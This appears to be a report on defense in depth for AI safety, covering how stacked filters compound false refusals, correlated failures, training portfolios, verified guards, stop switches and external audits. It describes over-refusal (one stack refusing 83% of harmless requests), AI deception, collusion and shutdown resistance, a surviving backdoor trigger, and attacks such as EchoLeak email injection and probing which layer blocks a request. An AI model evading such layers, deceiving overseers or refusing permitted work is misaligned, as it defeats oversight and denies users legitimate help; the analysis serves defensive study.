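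Hiding that information leaves honest users unable to tell whether to rephrase a question or complain about a faulty filter. It also conflicts with notices such as the one Anthropic shows when a fallback model takes over from Claude Fable. A notice that reveals only the change of model might be an acceptable compromise.

### How false refusals build up

A harmless request has to get past every layer too. If the layers wrongly refuse shares f₁, f₂ and so on of harmless requests, and do so independently, the whole stack refuses

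F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) …

Ten layers that each refuse 1% would together refuse 9.6%.

When layers tend to make the same mistakes, they refuse fewer harmless requests in total but miss more harmful ones. Two layers that each refuse 5% of harmless requests together refuse 9.75% if they are independent, but only 5% if they always refuse the same ones. A layer that differs from the others is therefore more likely to catch harmful requests they miss, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones they would have allowed.

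Alotaibi and Ahmed measured refusals of harmless requests, using 100 written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8% of them without any safeguard and between 8% and 39% with one layer. At least one of these single-layer systems refused 60% of the requests, so the full stack would be expected to refuse 60%, but it refused 83%.

The extra refusals came from interactions between the layers. The stack refused 23 requests that no layer refused by itself. Two of the layers change the instructions or text that the model receives, and together they can cause it to refuse a request that it would have answered with either one alone. The formula for F cannot predict this because it assumes that each layer behaves the same way in the stack as it does alone.

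On another set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398. The requests in both sets resemble harmful ones, which makes them harder than ordinary traffic, but no company could sell a product that refuses so much. The high refusal rate also makes the stack's low attack success less impressive. The guard model alone allowed 3% of attacks from the large search and refused 26% of the 100 harmless counterparts. Adding the other six layers reduced attack success by about one percentage point and raised false refusals by 57 points. The additional layers might have helped more against the AI attacker.

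Tests that tolerate many false refusals can make a stack of safeguards look stronger than a commercial version would be. McKenzie and colleagues allowed their filters a false alarm rate of 15%, which they say is far higher than a practical system could accept. With a realistic limit, the filters would miss more attacks.

### Where the studies agree and differ

Three of the studies compare joint failures with the number expected under independence:

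| Study | Parts | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 programs by students | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 programs by AI | About 115 | 429 |
| Yang | Two AI judges | About 6 | 29 |
| Yang | Fixed rules and one AI judge | About 8 | 7 |

The sizes of the gaps can't be compared across studies because they depend on the number of parts and how often each one fails. But parts that work in similar ways consistently fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Redundancy still had some value in all the studies. Yang's second judge caught half of what the first one missed, and the output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 test stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other safeguards.

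The studies differ on whether using different kinds of safeguard solves the problem. Yang's results suggest that it can, at least for the threats that the rules cover. Alotaibi and Ahmed also used several kinds of layer, yet most of them gave little protection against the large search. Their results don't contradict Yang's. The only layer in their stack that didn't involve a model, the filter for unusual tokens, blocked almost nothing on Vicuna, so the results don't show whether its failures are independent.

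The studies differ more in who chose the inputs. Knight and Leveson used random inputs, as did Ron and colleagues, and Yang used a fixed collection, so the correlations in those studies describe how often failures happen to coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attackers searched for inputs that worked, and how much a layer helped depended on the attacker and the model the layer protected. A company that quotes a joint miss rate should therefore also state which attacks it used. Fixed rules and an AI judge came closest to independence, but none of these studies tested that pair on agents' actions against an attacker who adapts to both.

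## Which defense-in-depth proposals avoid a shared weakness?

None of the main proposals completely avoids a shared weakness. The most promising include a layer that doesn't rely on any model's judgment, such as a hard limit on what an agent's account may do, or a layer that the AI company doesn't run, such as suppliers' checks on orders for dangerous materials. Combinations of training methods share the most weaknesses. The layers around a hosted model are more varied, but one company controls them all.

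### Layers that one company runs

Dung and Mai point out that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse. Those plans, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), combine refusal training with monitoring, limits on access and protection of the weights against theft. Google DeepMind also plans for the possibility that its training fails, in which case monitoring and access limits should contain a model even if its aims are harmful.

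An early, non-binding plan from Anthropic describes a similar design with four main layers. Access controls limit who may use a model and for what. Classifiers check requests and answers in real time, and slower classifiers examine conversations more thoroughly afterwards. Finally, the company looks for new jailbreaks and responds quickly when it finds one.

An access check can turn away a suspicious customer whose requests would all look innocent, and a slow review can connect requests that a fast classifier checks one at a time. But the slower layers mostly act after the model has answered, so they limit how long an attack keeps working. If criminals use a jailbreak 50 times a day, closing it after two days instead of thirty cuts the number of harmful answers from 1,500 to 100, though this doesn't help if the first answer was all they needed.

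The classifiers are themselves models trained on similar data, and such models tend to miss the same cases. The layers also share an owner, whose managers can weaken any layer.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Anthropic says the new version reinforces what had worked and makes its decisions more transparent. The July update of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for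 risk reports and outside review of them.

A company's decision to switch off its safeguards is a single point of failure, however many layers that company runs. A law that holds companies to their published frameworks would help, because harm would then require both that decision and a failure of enforcement. GovAI notes that such frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

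### A portfolio of training methods

Instead of surrounding a model with filters, a developer could train it to be safe in several ways and hope that at least one works. Dung and Mai examined seven such methods. Three are already easy to combine with the way companies train models:

- **Human feedback** is the familiar method in which people rate a model's answers.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of those people with a model that rates answers against written principles.
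- **Weak-to-strong training** has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one learns more than the supervisor's mistakes.

The other four are less alike. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Representation engineering changes directions in a model's activations, such as one associated with honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result and repeats the process. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

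Dung and Mai then asked how each method would fare under seven conditions. A method "fails" in the table if the condition gives it a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

| Method | Developers won't pay for safety | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking is as hard as doing | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
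| Human feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong training | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
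| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Early deception means a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims early in training. Emergent misalignment is bad behavior across many subjects after training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Dangerous generalization means a model behaves well in training but differently in new situations. This is the most widely shared weakness and threatens every method except Scientist AI. Four other conditions each threaten four methods.

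The paper's text attributes weaknesses to some methods that its table does not. It describes iterated amplification as prone to deception and collusion, and it counts extreme gains in ability as a weakness of Scientist AI. In contrast, according to the discussion, dangerous generalization is not a problem for representation engineering, although both the table and the detailed analysis count it as a failure. These inconsistencies matter to anyone choosing a method by counting the entries in its row.

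The table is more useful for checking combinations. If every method in a portfolio fails under the same condition, that condition alone can defeat the portfolio, which makes it a single point of failure. Applying this test gives:

| Portfolio | Conditions that threaten every method in it |
|---|---|
| Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | Five: gains in ability, deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, generalization |
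| The same three and representation engineering | Two: deception and generalization |
| Debate and representation engineering | One: generalization |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | None |

The first portfolio does so badly because its three methods all use the same sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Representation engineering instead works on the model's activations and doesn't need anyone to judge answers. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining it with debate.

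The combination in the last row is weaker than it looks, because developers may be unwilling to build Scientist AI, which would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. If they don't build it, only representation engineering remains, and either deception or bad generalization can defeat that. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue Scientist AI, since they face less commercial pressure. They also caution that nobody knows whether it would work with current training.

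All of this is reasoning about what might happen, without probabilities. The conditions may also occur together. For example, a sudden jump in ability could make answers harder to check and deception more effective. There is some experimental evidence of joint failure. Dung and Mai cite a study in which human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and training against attacks together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behavior.

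The effects of the training methods that shape an ordinary model are all stored in its weights, so anyone with a copy can train against all of them at once. Using a variety of methods therefore protects against mistakes in training much better than against tampering. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, so that a developer could switch to one of them if models began to resist shutdown.

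### Guards that engineers can verify

In Yang's tests of safeguards for agents, a list of fixed rules backed up an AI judge far better than a second AI judge did. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally for using conventional software because engineers can understand how it works. Critical systems often have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish a rate that low, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of the design, which nobody has for a large neural network.

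Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards that check its behavior while it runs and intervene when necessary. They give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a permitted block of airspace. Ordinary navigation software can tell when the aircraft leaves the block, and ordinary guidance software can take over, regardless of why the AI steered the wrong way.

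Such a guard changes how much anyone needs to know about independence. Let J be a failure of an AI judge and G a failure of the verified guard. Harm requires both, and whatever the correlation between them,

P(J and G) ≤ P(G)

If engineers can show that the guard fails at most once in a million demands, the whole system is at least that safe, even if the judge fails every time the guard does. Two learned layers don't provide that assurance. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, multiplying the rates gives one failure in 100 million, but without evidence of independence, engineers can safely claim only one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication simplistic. They see no feasible way to validate full independence, partly because some situations are hard for every component. Tests can still support modest confidence in independence or reveal its absence.

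Learned layers are still useful in this design. Nuclear plants usually have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system, which provides the safety guarantee. Emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them rarer. An AI judge could similarly reduce how often a cruder safeguard has to stop an agent's work, by sending doubtful actions back for another attempt.

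A safeguard can share a weakness with the AI it checks if both rely on the same information. In a self-driving car, simple software can check whether a planned maneuver is safe, but if it relies on the car's own perception, it can approve a maneuver that endangers a pedestrian the car hasn't detected. Similarly, a rule that reads an AI agent's description of its next action can fail if the description is wrong, so the rule should check the actual command.

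Like permissions, verified guards work much better for actions than for answers, because no conventional program can determine whether a paragraph about chemistry would help someone poison people. Sometimes developers can change the task to make a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it doesn't need to recognize other traffic, and they note that a medical advice system doesn't need to query its model about chemical weapons.

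Verification also covers only the rule as written. Software may perfectly enforce a ban on deleting files while the agent does equal damage by overwriting them. Proving that Yang's rules ran correctly would not have made them catch more in areas they weren't written for.

### Defenses outside the AI company

Guards, like filters, don't restrict someone who runs a private copy of an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, predicts that safeguards will sometimes fail and recommends preparing society to withstand the harm, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure and helping institutions get ready to respond to new threats.

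Screening of dangerous purchases is one of the more promising outside layers. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Let R be the removal of refusal, K the model's having the necessary knowledge, and B the purchase of the materials. A biological weapon then requires at least

W = R · K · B

R is close to certain for an open model, but editing the weights doesn't affect a supplier's screening of orders. That screening is physically and organizationally separate from the AI company, which makes it about as independent as any proposed layer.

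B has a weakness of its own. An attacker needs only one supplier who fills the order, so B is an OR gate:

B = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + …

If each of 20 suppliers independently had a 5% chance of filling a dangerous order, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. Getting suppliers that don't screen orders to start therefore matters more than improving screening at the best ones.

AI can also weaken this layer directly. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. So the same advance in AI could raise K and B together, though defenders can fix screening software much faster than they can fix downloaded weights.

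Hacking doesn't require a comparable purchase. The outer layer of defense against it is patched software, and many owners are slow to patch. Rules on platforms such as Hugging Face can make modified models harder to find, but copies remain elsewhere. One decision can't remove all these defenses, but nobody is responsible for keeping them all working.

### The power to stop a system

The remaining proposal gives people the authority to stop an AI system and sets hard limits on what it can do. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the danger as a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. In September, Microsoft followed this with a draft code of conduct for its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code should guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs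 Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code binds only Microsoft's own models, so it does not protect a customer who runs another company's model on Microsoft's servers.

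A model that learns such a code stores it in the same weights as its refusals, so its willingness to stop could fail for the same reasons, including bad generalization and later fine-tuning. A switch that ends the program or cancels the agent's passwords works without the model's cooperation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that advanced models should be treated like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop one mid-task.

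Let A be the start of a harmful action, N a failure to notice it in time and X a failure of the switch. Then

H = A · (N + X)

Even a perfect off switch is useful only if a supervisor notices the problem in time. If an action becomes irreversible after two minutes and a supervisor glances at the agent once every ten minutes, the supervisor has only about a 20% chance of seeing the action in time. Adding supervisors helps only if they check at different times.

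*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists permission gates and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs) among the checks on an agent's actions. These hard limits work without anyone watching. The survey places other checks before and after them, including filters on what the agent reads, verification of its plans, and logs that show whether anyone has altered them. The checks differ enough to fail for different reasons, provided that the same language model doesn't run most of them.

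The survey also describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Permissions alone would probably not have prevented this, because reading a user's email and files is part of the assistant's job. Limits on which actions an agent can combine are more useful here. For example, an agent that has just read a message from a stranger could be blocked from sending data out until a person approves.

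Whoever runs the agent controls both the switch and the limits, so these safeguards protect a company from its own agent but not the public from a criminal who runs one.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Layers | What they catch | What they share | Who can remove them | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers around a hosted model | Refusal, classifiers, monitoring, access controls | Harmful requests, suspicious users, attacks spread over time | One owner; similar training data | The company | Tests of refusal and classifiers; little on monitoring or access |
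| Several training methods | Feedback, debate, changes to activations and others | Different causes of bad behavior | The same weights; dangerous generalization | Anyone with the weights | Mostly theoretical |
| Rules or verified guards beside AI judges | Conventional software, then a learned judge | Forbidden actions; doubtful actions | Information about the situation | Whoever runs the system | One test with fixed data; a verified guard needs no independence |
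| Defenses in society | Screening, platform rules, repaired software | Misuse of private copies | Uneven coverage; AI may weaken several | No single actor | Separate organizations, but no joint measurements |
| Human authority and hard limits | Stop switch, permissions, sandboxes | Agents that make mistakes or that outsiders hijack | One administrator; dependence on noticing | Whoever runs the agent | Clear in design, seldom measured |

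The best combination for a hosted agent is probably a verified limit on its actions, an AI judge for cases the limit can't cover, and an off switch that someone outside the product team controls. If a model's weights are public, an attacker can tamper with every defense except those in society, which are the least developed.

### Attackers who line up the holes

Critics argue that independence between layers doesn't matter against an intelligent attacker, because such an attacker doesn't draw cases at random. They say that someone who can beat each of five weak layers will beat all five at once, so the defender should have spent the money on one strong layer.

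How far this is true depends on what the attacker can learn. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past each of three independent layers. If the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep what worked while moving on to the next, the layers take about 100 attempts each, or 300 in all. If the attacker learns only whether the whole stack let the request through, the expected number is

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

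Hiding which layer refused a request, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend, tends to raise the number of attempts an attacker needs. Limiting attempts and closing suspicious accounts have the same effect. The defender loses this advantage whenever attackers can practice on their own copy of a layer.

Some layers also can't be defeated by the same method. Text that persuades every AI judge still can't give an agent a password it doesn't have. The critics are right about stacks of similar filters, and that one trustworthy layer is better than several untrustworthy ones. They are less persuasive about layers that take different skills or resources to defeat, especially if an early failure alerts the defender.

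### When redundancy makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a different case against redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure. He argued that extra components make a system more complicated and can add new ways for everything to fail together. People may also do less when they expect a colleague to step in. An organization that feels safer may take bigger risks, which uses up the protection it has gained.

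The effect of complexity is easy to work out. Let each layer miss a harmful request with probability p, independently of the others, and let each also have a small probability q of introducing a flaw that defeats the whole system. For small values, the chance of failure with n layers is roughly

pⁿ + n · q

If each layer independently has a 10% chance (p) of missing an attack and a one-in-1,000 chance (q) of creating a new way for it to succeed, the risk is 10.1% with one layer, 1.2% with two and 0.40% with three. A fourth layer raises the risk slightly, to 0.41%, and a fifth raises it to 0.50%. Nobody knows q for a real AI system, but it isn't zero. Claude Fable's classifiers, for example, sometimes switch an agent's work to a fallback model that is easier to hijack.

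Sagan's last worry has a parallel at xAI, where a fixed safety prompt reduced the training one model needed and may have left a weaker backup if the prompt fails. A company can guard against this by setting a minimum standard that each layer must meet with the others switched off. It can also make a named person responsible for each layer, so that nobody can assume the next team will catch a mistake.

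This is a reason to prefer a few well-understood layers to a long list, but not to go back to one safeguard. In the calculation, three layers were still 25 times as safe as one.

### What another layer is worth

Safeguard layers cost money, slow answers down and block harmless requests. Dung and Mai call the total burden of making a system safe its "safety tax" and argue that a high tax tempts developers to skip the safeguard altogether.

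Let s be the share of requests that are harmful, ΔP the reduction in the joint miss rate from a new layer, and ΔF the increase in false refusals. With h and c again standing for the harm of a miss and the cost of a false refusal, the layer is worth adding when

s × ΔP × h > (1 − s) × ΔF × c

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, adding six layers to a guard model cut one attack's success rate by about one percentage point but raised refusals of harmless requests by 57 points. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, those layers are worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is at least about 570,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The ratio would be lower for ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in the tests resembled harmful ones and so were more likely to be refused. A company should vary the number of layers by subject, because even such an extreme ratio may be justified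 for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it obviously isn't for rude language.

### How to show that no single point remains

A developer should first name the top event and list everything the safeguards against it depend on, such as the people who can edit the system prompt, the account that controls the servers, and any model that two filters share.

The most direct test is to remove one safeguard at a time and attack the rest. If removing a safeguard pushes the attack success rate above the developer's limit, that safeguard is a single point of failure. Seven safeguards require seven such tests, plus 21 more to cover every pair. The attackers need to look for new attacks in each test, because an attack that suited the full set of safeguards may be a poor choice once one is removed.

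Testing a system by removing one layer at a time can miss a shared dependency. If two filters run on the same guard model, each will look replaceable as long as the other still works. The developer should also disable the dependencies themselves, such as by shutting down the guard model, cutting a connection or letting a password expire. These tests also show whether the system fails open.

Attacks on the complete stack come next. If none of n random harmful requests gets through, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

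3 / n

Showing that fewer than one request in 10,000 gets through takes about 30,000 blocked requests in a row. For one in a million, it takes about three million. The result holds only for requests like those in the test. Testing by skilled attackers who have time and some knowledge of the design provides evidence that random requests can't, but their failure doesn't show what fraction of requests would get through.

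A safety case brings this evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, developers might argue that no single failure would let an anonymous user get detailed help with a biological weapon. For each component, they would then give evidence that the others would still prevent this if it failed. Readers can check the argument for weak steps, such as treating two safeguards as independent only because their suppliers have different names.

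A safety case can become outdated as soon as the system changes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking whether its lesser claims still hold, as an early warning. For example, a self-driving car should stay a meter away from pedestrians, and if it often comes closer, something is wrong even if it has hit nobody. An AI company could similarly track the share of harmful requests that only the last layer stopped. If that share rises, the earlier layers are getting weaker or attackers are getting better, and the company learns this before any harmful output gets through.

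Finally, someone outside the company should check the argument. The auditor needs to be able to switch off any safeguard in a test copy of the system, choose its own attacks, and read the record of changes. A company that picks the auditor, pays it and decides what it may publish can weaken the audit much as it can weaken any other layer.

Governments have begun to ask for such checks. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies' commitments are voluntary, but an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains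 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who only reads a company's policies could approve a system that depends entirely on one classifier, so the standards should require tests with safeguards switched off.
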